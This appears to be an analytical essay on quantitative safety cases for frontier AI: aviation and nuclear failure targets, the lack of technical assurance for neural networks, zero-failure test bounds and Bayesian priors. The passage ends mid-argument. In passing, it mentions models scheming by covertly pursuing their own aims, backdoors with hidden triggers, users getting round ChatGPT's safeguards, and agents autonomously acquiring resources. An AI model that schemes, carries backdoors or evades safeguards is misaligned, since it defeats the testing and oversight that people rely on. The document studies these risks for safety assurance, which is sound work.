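# Lack of technical assurances for advanced AI and what it means for quantitative safety cases

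## Safety cases and the technical assurances behind them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, military aircraft, railways and petrochemical installations. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the method's formal introduction to 1965, in the UK nuclear industry. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) links its spread to a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Assurance had traditionally meant following design rules, and after the accidents critics objected that this did not push developers to examine the safety of the whole system. Under a safety case regime, the developer chooses the methods and must explain why the result is safe enough.

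Since 2024, researchers and companies have been trying to adapt safety cases to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), several leading developers referred to safety cases in their risk management frameworks by late 2025, but adoption was limited and specialists still disagreed about whether safety cases suit general-purpose AI.

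A quantitative safety case includes a number, such as a failure rate (the probability of a specified harmful failure per use, per task or per hour) or a probability of severe harm. Aircraft makers can justify very small probabilities partly because their engineers understand why an aircraft behaves as it does. Nobody understands frontier AI models that well. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), written by an international group of AI scientists, expresses hope for quantitative assurances like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but acknowledges that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave.

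### The parts of a safety case

Writers on AI mostly take their definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS, 2024), part of the Ministry's online manual for equipment projects, defines it as an organised argument, with evidence behind it, for the safety of a system in one particular use and setting. The argument has to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid".

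Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that a system's hazards all lie in its environment, so it makes no sense to discuss the safety of a mechanism by itself. The two were among the first engineers to propose structured safety cases. They note that the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but judges software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. By the same reasoning, a safety case can be made for a deployment of a language model but not for the model by itself.

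*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses a template whose main claim is that deploying a certain AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two sub-claims support the main one. The first is that the system would not, in any realistic setting, help attackers who use conventional methods, even with its safeguards removed. The second is that the system poses no risk of novel kinds of attack. The argument linking these to the main claim is that an attack uses either known methods or new ones, so a system that helps with neither adds no unacceptable risk. Evidence for the first sub-claim might come from trials that give the system realistic hacking tasks, along with a report from outside testers who tried to get the most out of it. This is called an inability argument because it rests on the system lacking the capability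 to cause the harm.

People who assemble safety cases tend to neglect the argument because evidence can seem sufficient on its own. Feakins and colleagues find this fault in the template that Barrett's group uses, which attaches evidence directly to the claim about novel attacks without any reasoning to connect them. If a model fails to invent a new attack in a hundred attempts, readers still need a reason to think that those attempts would have succeeded if the model had the ability. Assurance engineers call a specific doubt of this kind a defeater, because it undermines a step of the case if it proves correct. In the approach that Bloomfield and Rushby favour, the people assembling a case must refute every defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk before the case is finished.

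Buhl and colleagues add two parts that a case needs and the small example leaves implicit. The scope is the set of conditions under which the case holds, and the objectives define "safe enough". Their sketch of a case for an imagined frontier model includes both. The model has a trillion parameters, anyone with a free online account can use it, and a second AI system monitors for violations of the usage policy. The case covers a year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts that people build around the model, and a limited amount of further training. Beyond either limit, the developer must write a new case. The objective is to keep the probability that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths below 10⁻⁷ a year. That figure is an illustration, and Buhl and colleagues do not claim that anyone could show a real model meets it.

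Critics within safety engineering also complain that safety cases can give false assurance, because an adequate one is hard to write and review, as Buhl and colleagues report. British engineers call this failure "paper safety", meaning a case that people write to confirm a decision they have already made. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, although practitioners mostly think it does.

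### Three places for a number

Barrett and colleagues distinguish three ways for a probability to enter a safety case, drawing on earlier work by Bloomfield and Rushby.

A number can be part of the safety claim itself, where it gives the frequency or chance of harm in the world. The cyber claim then changes from "no unacceptable risk" to something like "the probability that misuse causes more than X billion dollars of damage is no more than Z per cent", and the whole case has to support that figure.

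A probability can also measure confidence in a claim, meaning how likely the claim is to be true given the argument and the evidence. Barrett et al. give the example of a weather forecaster who says that tomorrow will be sunny. If past records show that such forecasts fail one time in twenty, the forecaster can attach 95 per cent confidence to this one. The 95 per cent describes the reliability of the forecasting and is separate from the forecast's content, so it could equally apply to a forecast that was itself a probability, such as a 70 per cent chance of rain.

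A complete quantitative safety case needs both a failure probability and a level of confidence in the case itself, and people easily confuse the two. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour, sustained for twenty hours, held with 95 per cent confidence. Engineers reach the 10⁻⁹ by reliability analysis, while the 95 per cent comes from expert judgement about that analysis. The remaining 5 per cent is the chance that the case is wrong, not the chance of an accident. If the case is wrong, the true failure rate could be almost anything.

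Barrett and colleagues express the degree of belief that a deployed system will be safe as P_dss = f(P_c, P_conf), where P_c is the probability of safety that the claim asserts and P_conf is the confidence in the argument for that claim. They do not specify f, but the formula shows a choice that every developer faces. A developer can claim that the system poses no cyber risk, which sets P_c to 1 but lowers P_conf because the claim is very hard to support, or make a weaker claim and support it better. Bloomfield and Rushby advise developers who want to defend a particular probability of harm to state that probability in the claim and argue for it explicitly, because a confidence figure calculated afterwards from the argument's structure gives little information about harm.

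The remaining route is indirect. A developer shows that it followed a standard that ties a given amount of rigour to a given level of risk, as ISO 26262 does for the electronics in cars and DO-178C does for aircraft software. The developer never measures the finished product's failure rate, so the argument's credibility depends on whether the prescribed rigour produces the implied rate. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that safety engineers have long had reservations on that point. Barrett and colleagues observe that no such standard exists for frontier AI, so each developer decides for itself how much assurance is enough.

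### Targets in aviation and nuclear power

The best-known numerical target in safety engineering comes from civil aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets it out in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular that explains how manufacturers of large aircraft can show that their systems comply with the law. Under this target, failures with worse effects have to be rarer.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable average probability per flight hour |
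|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | On the order of 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, distress and possibly injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | On the order of 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ |

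The FAA describes a catastrophic failure that meets its limit as one that nobody expects to see in the entire service life of all aircraft of one type. A billion flight hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying, so manufacturers calculate the probability from the failure rates of parts instead of measuring it in flight. Suppose a catastrophe requires two failures, one of which can stay hidden. If the hidden fault is present with a probability of one in a thousand and the other component fails at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, the product is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which meets the target. The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent, so the FAA tells manufacturers to look for common causes that could produce both. It also forbids any design in which a single failure leads to catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

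The FAA treats these numbers as guidelines without the force of law. Meeting them provides some evidence that a design complies, but that evidence may not be sufficient. Calculated values complement engineering judgement and do not replace it. The agency considers it infeasible at present to estimate the probability of errors by crew or maintenance staff. It has also found no way to assign probabilities to the many situations that can lead to an emergency evacuation, so for certain evacuation equipment it accepts particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. For complex, highly integrated systems, where nobody can test every state, manufacturers may rely on what the FAA calls development assurance, a disciplined process of setting requirements and checking the design against them. The process must be more rigorous when a possible failure would be more severe.

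Nuclear power relies heavily on bounding the worst case. Buhl and colleagues note that a regulator must approve the safety case before licensing a plant's construction or operation. Engineers establish what Bloomfield and Rushby describe as a design basis, a set of justified worst events that the plant must withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami or the heaviest object that might crash into the reactor building. In operation, protection systems keep the reactor within an envelope of pressure, temperature, neutron flux and coolant flow. A few measurements from outside the core are enough to determine whether the plant is still within that envelope. Engineers can express the reliability of such a protection system as a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails to act when needed.

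How small any such number should be is a social question that technical work does not answer. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a British public inquiry into nuclear safety helped to bring together the questions of who bears a risk and who benefits from it. British regulators require risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means an operator keeps reducing a risk until the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the gain. Feakins and colleagues think this principle is particularly useful for frontier AI. Safety engineers usually combine the probability of a harm with its severity, but the severity of a harm such as human extinction looks infinite, so even a negligible probability produces an unusable answer.

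### What technical assurance is

"Technical assurance" has no standard definition. Here it means a reason, based on how a system works, to expect its behaviour in untested cases to stay within stated limits. Test results cover only the cases tried, so engineers need technical assurance to draw conclusions about the rest.

Bridge building shows how theory lets engineers use a limited number of trials to predict cases outside them. A builder without theory can send the heaviest available train across a finished bridge, but learns only that the bridge held that train on that day. With a theory of structures, the builder can calculate the stress in each member under loads that nobody has yet applied, and add a margin. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) reports that about 25 per cent of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theoretical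 understanding of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison is rough because the two rates come from different sources, and theory probably deserves only part of the credit, since better steel, building codes and regular inspection arrived in the same period.

Engineers usually draw technical assurance from five sources: a written specification of what the system must do, a theory that predicts its behaviour between tested points, components of known reliability, the ability to trace a behaviour back to the design decision that produced it, and operating conditions (the inputs, users, tools and surroundings covered by the safety claim) that they keep reasonably stable. Few systems have all five in full, but an aircraft or a power station has a good deal of each.

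Bloomfield and Rushby show where trained neural networks depart from traditional assurance practice. Traditionally, engineers describe the environment, write down what the system must do, search for hazards, write safety requirements to address them and check that the requirements cover them. Then they specify how the system will work, build it, verify it against the specification and gather everything into a safety case. Any system based on machine learning is difficult to specify and verify in this way, because nobody has strong knowledge of how a learned system operates in a particular instance. General-purpose models are harder still to assure, because the developer does not know what people will use them for and so cannot properly describe the environment or search it for hazards. Whoever builds an application on the model has to do those tasks.

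### What a trained network has of each

#### Specification

An autopilot's specification might require the aircraft to hold its altitude within a certain range in one mode, and anyone with an altimeter can check this. Developers of AI models also state aims. The imagined model in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, for example, is trained to be "helpful, harmless, and honest", but no instrument measures harmlessness. A formal specification that an AI system must never harm a human would need formal definitions of harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues, who advocate this kind of specification, say that neither is easy to formalise in general, although theoretical proposals exist. They also stress that what a developer specifies tends to differ from what the developer meant.

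Specifications are more feasible for narrow problems. Developers can sometimes define harm concretely in a narrow setting, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists AI-written code, the software around a model and the measures used to contain the model as targets for precise specification and proof. These specifications would not cover the model's general behavior, which most safety claims are about.

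If aviation is a guide, this gap may matter more than any other. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has been caused by a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements, and investigators have attributed the failures to the requirements themselves. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor feeding an automatic control system. So even an industry with decades of practice still goes wrong mainly when defining safe behaviour, a task that developers of general-purpose models have barely begun.

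#### Theory

Neural networks have no equivalent of the structural theory that engineers use for bridges. Dalrymple and colleagues describe such a theory as a rigorous account of how deep networks generalise, which would justify engineers in extrapolating from tests on a limited set of inputs to a wider one. They cite several lines of mathematical work towards this account, but say only that it "might enable" such extrapolation in the future.

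Their paper also gives a reason why plain interpolation is unsafe in the meantime. A bridge that carries 50 tonnes and 70 tonnes will also carry 60. But cryptographers have shown that someone can plant a backdoor in a model, a hidden trigger that switches on different behaviour, and make the backdoor cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger. A tester then cannot infer from good behaviour on a great many similar inputs how the model will behave on the one that contains the trigger.

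Developers can at least roughly forecast capability. The evidence in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes an extrapolation of trends to predict how much more a model will be able to do once users have improved the tools around it. Such forecasts may help developers estimate when an inability argument will stop holding, but they concern overall performance and do not predict what a model will do with a particular request.

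#### Components

The calculation behind the one-in-a-billion target works because an aircraft consists of parts that fail separately and have known failure rates. In the general form given by Dalrymple and colleagues, if two redundant components fail independently, each at a rate of at most 1/n, the pair fails at a rate of at most 1/n². This formula can't be applied to a neural network, because nobody knows how to divide the learned weights into parts that each have a job and a failure rate. The chips that run the network have failure rates, but harmful output seldom comes from a broken chip. It usually comes from the weights working as they normally do. Researchers studying the internal mechanisms of models hope to find such parts in the weights, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if they succeed, this kind of calculation might work for a single network.

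Redundancy is easier to get outside the network, for instance by having several different models screen requests for malicious ones, but the models' failures may not be independent. Bloomfield and Rushby have no doubt that diverse components raise reliability overall, but they warn that the gain is very hard to quantify and that engineers "cannot simply assume that failures are independent". Two models with similar training data may well overlook the same attack. Adding a second screening model probably makes the system safer, but it does not justify squaring the failure rate in the safety case.

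#### Traceability

Under ASEMS, the Ministry of Defence requires every safety case to include evidence that engineers can trace each derived safety requirement to and from its source. Aviation software gets much of its assurance from verification, which Bloomfield and Rushby say consists mainly of code review, static analysis (automated checking of the code without running it) and testing, with very little formal proof. These methods are slow and expensive, and they work because an engineer can read a line of code and ask why it is there.

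Developers of frontier models can also list their decisions, such as which data they used, how long they trained the model and what kind of fine-tuning they did. But an automated process then sets an enormous number of weights. No one can trace a decision through those weights to a particular answer, and reviewers have no equivalent of lines of code to read.

Developers can sometimes show in aggregate that a design decision changes a model's behaviour. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, on training a model to reason about safety rules before it acts. The developers reported that this training cut scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. The result is useful, but it was measured in situations that the testers devised. It does not explain why the remaining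 cases persist, so it gives no reason to expect the same rate elsewhere.

#### Operating conditions

An aircraft's flight manual sets limits on the speeds, altitudes and weather in which it may fly, and its crew are trained to know them. The FAA expects equipment to operate in conditions no harsher than those for which the manufacturer qualified it. Developers release general-purpose models to the public with hardly any such limits. People use the models in open-ended ways, connect them to new tools and try to break their rules. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the use of powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations, and conclude that developers should assume conditions will change.

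Developers have more control over operating conditions than over theory or components. They can restrict access, keep a model version fixed, monitor use and state an expiry condition, as the Buhl sketch does with its allowances for better tools and further training. A company that offers a model for one task to trained staff can describe its operating conditions about as well as many conventional manufacturers can.

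The gaps therefore have two causes, and narrowing the model's use helps with only one of them. The missing specification and unstable conditions come largely from the model's generality, so a developer who deploys it for a limited purpose partly fixes both. The lack of a predictive theory, of components with known failure rates and of traceable design comes from how the network learned, and it persists in even the narrowest deployment. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that without detailed understanding of how a model works, assurance has to use methods that treat it as a black box, such as random testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), and that these "deliver very low confidence". They recommend the usual engineering practice of placing a strongly assured component next to a weakly assured one, for example a guard that checks every output.

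### Safety inferred from faults not found

Testing is the evidence developers have, so the safety cases proposed so far for frontier models rely on it, mostly at release. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, regard this as a basic departure from the method that the proposals claim to follow. They write that such a case treats a system as safe "because the developer cannot find issues with the system upon deployment". In aerospace, they say, systems are safe to deploy because engineers made decisions throughout development to reduce the chance of harm, and test flights without crashes are only a small part of the reason. Manufacturers do test, for example by checking the effect of bird strikes, but the test is one step in a long argument.

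The Ministry of Defence's rules reflect conventional practice for safety cases. The policy in ASEMS's *Safety Cases* (2023) requires project teams to maintain a safety case throughout a system's life, and the fuller guidance has them start it at the concept stage so that it can influence the design. A search that finds no problems can be weak evidence of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in great detail over several months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

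Proposals for frontier AI justify safety cases by the method's record in aviation and nuclear power. The York paper argues that this record doesn't support proposals that leave out the techniques that produced it, such as hazard analysis from the start of a project and control of risk at each stage. The paper allows for the newness of the field and acknowledges that some of the work it criticises mentions earlier stages of development. It disputes the view in that literature that arguments from a company's organisation and training culture matter only for systems of low capability, and argues that an opaque and highly capable system needs a sound organisation around it even more.

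The paper's diagnosis seems right, but its remedy provides less assurance for a neural network than for an aero engine. Its worked example concerns a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The training data is too large for the developer to remove all of this knowledge from it. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests, adds training in reasoning about safety rules because the first measure is imperfect, and finally accepts and documents the remaining risk. This gives a better record than a single test at the end, and it would show a reviewer where a risk arose and who accepted it. But the developer knows the effect of each measure only from testing, whereas an engineer can use theory to predict the effect of thickening a turbine blade before anyone runs the engine. Careful decisions throughout development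 provide technical assurance only to the extent that someone can predict their consequences, and for learned behaviour that ability is mostly missing. The paper itself predicts that many quantitative methods from safety engineering will be difficult to apply to such systems.

A lack of technical assurances does not show that a system is unsafe. Reviewers of a safety case assume that a system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise, as Buhl and colleagues describe, but this assumption only assigns the burden of proof and is not evidence about the system. According to the figures in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, about three quarters of the bridges of the 1870s outlasted the decade, although their builders had no better theory than the builders of the bridges that fell. A frontier model may likewise behave well for its whole service life, but its developer cannot derive that from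 how the model works and has to support any numerical safety claim in some other way.

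## How many failure-free tests a numerical claim needs

Without technical assurance, a developer can still run a model many times and estimate its failure rate from the number of harmful failures. The best possible result is no failures, and a simple formula gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible after that result. By this formula, modest claims need relatively few tests, but testing falls far short of supporting the one-in-a-billion claims made in aviation.

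### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a model fails any given test with probability p, and the tests are independent, so that the result of one has no effect on the next. The model passes a single test with probability 1 − p, and it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A model with a high failure rate rarely gets through a long series, so a tester who sees n clean results can rule out high values of p. With a confidence level c of 95 per cent, the tester rules out every p that would have produced a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest value that remains satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − c, and solving for p gives the bound:

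p = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n)

For large n this bound is very close to −ln(1 − c)/n, which is about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence and 4.6/n at 99 per cent.

| Clean tests in a row | Failure rate ruled out at 95 per cent |
|---|---|
| 29 | 1 in 10 or higher |
| 299 | 1 in 100 or higher |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 or higher |
| About 3 million | 1 in a million or higher |
| About 3 billion | 1 in a billion or higher |

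Claiming a failure rate ten times lower requires ten times as many failure-free tests. If each test is an hour of operation, the last row requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

A model must also fail much less often than the claimed rate to be likely to pass. A model that fails once in 1,000 tests on average has only a 5 per cent chance of passing 2,995 in a row. To have a 95 per cent chance, its true failure rate must be about 1 in 58,000. If one test fails, the tester needs about 4,700 tests in total, with no other failures, to support the same claim.

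The 95 per cent confidence level in this formula means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a run of tests with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the safety claim is true and the rate is below the bound. To work out that probability, the tester also needs a view of how likely different failure rates were before testing began. The formula assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that the tests resemble actual use, which is often doubtful for AI models.

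### How many failures a bound permits

A bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate still allows many failures when a model is widely used. If a developer has 2,995 clean tests and the model gets a million requests a day, the evidence is compatible with about 1,000 failures a day. Three million clean tests would bring this down to one a day. Keeping the expected number of failures below one takes about three times as many clean tests as there will be uses, so keeping it below one a year would take more than a billion.

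These tests count failures, which do not always cause harm. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for evaluating deployed AI systems that nobody has yet validated empirically. It defines the expected loss from one use as the probability of a failure, multiplied by the probability that the failure leads to harm despite the controls around the model, multiplied by the average severity of that harm. Tests of the model alone measure only the probability of a failure. A developer can also apply the zero-failure bound to the controls. If a filter catches 299 out of 299 harmful outputs, the tester can rule out a miss rate of 1 in 100 or higher. Combined with a model failure rate below 1 in 1,000, that gives fewer than 1 harm in 100,000 uses, or fewer than ten a day at a million requests a day.

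This multiplication doesn't require the filter and the model to fail independently, because the miss rate is measured on outputs where the model has already failed. However, those 299 outputs must resemble the failures that will occur in use. The chances of error also add up, so two bounds that each have 95 per cent confidence give only 90 per cent confidence in their product. Srivastava also points out that harm can occur without any technical failure, through misuse or behaviour the developer intended, and no count of failures includes those cases.

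### What flight software engineers concluded

Software engineers faced the same problem in the early 1990s, as computers took over critical functions in aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a flight system that must have no more than a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this limit runs for an average of ten billion hours between failures, so a tester running one copy until it failed should expect to wait about 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten.

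Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to less than 0.001 as testers removed the first six bugs. Extending the trend, they estimated that the last bug testers had to remove for each program to meet the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why progress slows. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later bug takes longer to find and removing it improves reliability less. They cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can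 also introduce a new fault, so engineers can trust the repaired program only after another long run without failures. The same is true when an AI developer retrains a model after a failed test, because the earlier clean results came from a model with different weights.

Another hope was redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote. The system then fails only when at least two versions fail on the same input. Butler and Finelli show that if each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, a system that runs once a second has about a 10⁻⁸ probability of failing each hour. Without independence, that probability could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻². Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict.

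Longer experiments cannot establish independence at the required level either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A tester who ran the system for a century would probably see no joint failure. If the tester then assumed independence, the calculated failure rate would be several hundred times lower than the true one. Butler and Finelli conclude that in experiments of this kind, "negative results are possible, but never positive results". They saw only two options, relaxing the reliability requirement or giving up on establishing it by experiment, and found neither appealing.

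Butler and Finelli's calculations suggest that this kind of testing could be more practical for language models. A flight computer processes ten or more inputs a second, so a small hourly failure rate requires an extremely small failure rate per input, about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ in their example. Testing takes less time if a system receives inputs rarely and testers can run them quickly. By their calculation, a system with one input a day could meet the same target after about sixteen months of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. A language model also handles separate requests, so a developer can run thousands of them at once. For short exchanges, a few million tests are probably affordable.

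Someone still has to decide whether each answer was a failure, and Butler and Finelli warn that this often takes longer than producing the answer. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of the debate two decades on, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that cheap computing had made very long test runs feasible, so the limit was increasingly whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the procedure for judging results. Nobody can read three million conversations, so an AI developer will normally use another model to grade them. If that grader misses half of the failures at random, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles. If it cannot recognise a certain kind of harm, the tests will record no failures of that kind, however many the developer runs.

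### What the tester believed beforehand

Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper treats a clean record as evidence that changes an existing belief. This is the Bayesian approach, in which a person starts with a prior, a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it as results arrive. After t₀ hours without a failure, their formula gives the probability of surviving a further t hours as:

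((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

The numbers a and b represent the prior. If a is 1, b works like failure-free hours that the observer credits to the system before the test starts. With a = 1 and b = 0, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has probability t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is therefore an even chance that the system will fail within the next 1,000. An even chance of lasting a billion hours requires a billion failure-free hours of testing.

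Littlewood and Strigini then ask what it would take to claim a median of a million hours before failure after only 1,000 hours of testing. The observer essentially has to believe in the million hours already, because 999,000 of them come from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini accept a strong prior if it has a scientific foundation, and they examine where such a prior could come from.

A good record with earlier products is not enough to show that a new one is ultra-reliable. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer began with no opinion of it, the probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next product falls short. Even this figure assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and nobody knows how to measure similarity for software. Proofs apply to a formal description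 of the product and its surroundings, and reality may differ from that description. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not dramatically. "Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems" concludes that "no solution exists, at present" for showing ultra-high reliability in systems that depend on complex software.

They do not think the one-in-a-billion target is unreasonable. For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over thirty years, it implies a probability of about 0.1 that one such failure occurs, which seems sensible for one critical system among many. But it is hard to show, before a product enters service, that it meets the target. One remedy they discuss is to design the surrounding system so that the software does not have to be that reliable. British nuclear industry guidelines at the time did not allow engineers to assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand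 for safety-critical software.

The prior matters even more when a system comes with no technical assurance. Suppose a developer wants to claim that a model causes a certain harm at most once in a million uses. For simplicity, assume that the true rate is either one in a million or one in 10,000. The table gives the probability that the true rate is one in a million after a run of failure-free tests, for three people with different priors.

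| Probability of the better rate before testing | After 3,000 clean tests | After 30,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 99.3 per cent | 99.9 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 57 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 13 per cent | 68 per cent |

Three thousand clean tests hardly change anyone's mind, because a model with the worse rate would also pass them about three times out of four. Thirty thousand tests bring the three people's opinions closer together, but only because the calculation excludes every rate between the two. If the alternative to one in a million were one in 100,000, 30,000 tests would shift their opinions about as little as 3,000 do here.

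An engineer who can calculate the stresses in a structure has grounds for starting in the top row. For a frontier model, nobody has a theory that favours one row over another. Claiming no opinion does not solve the problem, because ignorance can be expressed as numbers in several ways. If someone considers every failure rate between zero and one equally likely, 3,000 clean tests would give the one-in-a-million claim a probability of 0.3 per cent. If they instead consider each tenfold range equally likely, from one in a hundred million up to certain failure, the same tests would give it 47 per cent. Both priors look neutral, and the test results cannot show which one the developer should have used.

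For some software, engineers can also argue that a program may have no faults. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini observe that good development practice aims to remove every bug, so using it is evidence that a program may be perfect rather than evidence for any particular failure rate above zero. If an engineer can justify, say, a 90 per cent chance that a short program contains no faults, failure-free tests increase that probability. A general-purpose model that fails on some known prompts cannot be perfect, so its developer cannot argue this way.

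Engineers can still support some numerical claims about software. How strong those claims can be depends on the system, the evidence available about it and how much engineers already know about similar systems. Readers of the 1993 paper often credited it with a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴ per demand, but the 2011 review rejects that reading. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Where they can, he argues, merely following a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is difficult.

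### Attempts to learn more from each test

The zero-failure bound treats all tests alike and uses only whether each one failed. Researchers have tried to support stronger claims with the same number of tests by choosing the tests better or recording more than pass or fail. Each approach relies on an assumption in place of some of the tests the bound would otherwise require.

#### Searching for failures

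A tester who can guess where failures are likely doesn't need to wait for them to appear by chance. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, tried this at DeepMind on two simulated agents, one that drove a car and one that kept a humanoid body standing. The humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 attempts. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a single fall, more than the agent's whole training had used.

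Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide training data, so they used data from earlier stages of its training, when it failed more often. They then ran the finished agent from the starting positions that the predictor rated most dangerous. In the median case, random testing needed 198 times as many attempts to find a failure for the car and 3,100 times as many for the humanoid.

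Finding a failure does not show how often failures occur, because the tester has deliberately chosen hard cases. The study corrected for this with importance sampling, which gives a failure less weight the more the tester has over-selected its starting position. If the tester picks a position a hundred times more often than it would naturally occur, a failure there counts as a hundredth of a failure. To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, with 95 per cent reliability, the humanoid needed 15,000 attempts instead of 510,000, and the car needed 750 instead of 11,000. These gains of 34 and 14 times are useful but much smaller than the gains in finding a single failure, because an estimate of the rate has to account for every way of failing.

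The method depends on weaker versions of an agent failing in ways related to the final version's failures. If the predictor overlooks some dangerous starting positions, the estimate will often be too low. The method also needs a known distribution of starting conditions and a clear test of failure, which a simulator provides but general use of a language model does not. A language model's most worrying failures may also be ones that earlier versions were incapable of. A model that cannot plan a complicated cyberattack provides no examples for predicting when a more capable successor would attempt one.

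#### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Another approach estimates each prompt's probability of producing the harmful output instead of recording only whether the output appeared. Some prompts are much more likely than others to produce it, so the highest probability in a sample usually rises as the sample grows. If it rises in a regular way, a tester can extrapolate to the number of prompts that the model will receive after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) applies this kind of extrapolation to language models.

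Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one in ten million chance of producing the harmful output, the worst of 1,000 has a one in a million chance, and the worst of 10,000 has a one in 100,000 chance. If the pattern continued, the worst of a hundred million prompts would produce the output one time in ten. A tester who could estimate such small probabilities from the model itself could make this forecast without ever seeing the output.

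The forecast is reliable only if the pattern holds beyond the sample and the test prompts come from the same population as later prompts. A backdoor would break the pattern, and no sample without its trigger would reveal it. Users trying to cause harm will also send prompts that an ordinary sample doesn't contain.

#### Agents that work in steps

When an AI agent carries out a long task, evaluators have to decide what counts as one test. To estimate whether an agent could, for example, acquire resources on its own, they often divide the task into milestones, start the agent from a prepared state at each one and run it several times. The agent's success is the dangerous event here, so a clean record is one in which every run fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how likely an agent with such a record is to finish the whole task in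 a campaign of many attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone.

The number of failure-free tests needed depends heavily on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent succeeds at each with probability p. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. Such a run could begin at B − 3 places in a campaign of B attempts, so the chance of finishing is at most (B − 3) × p⁴. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes anywhere in the campaign, which is far easier.

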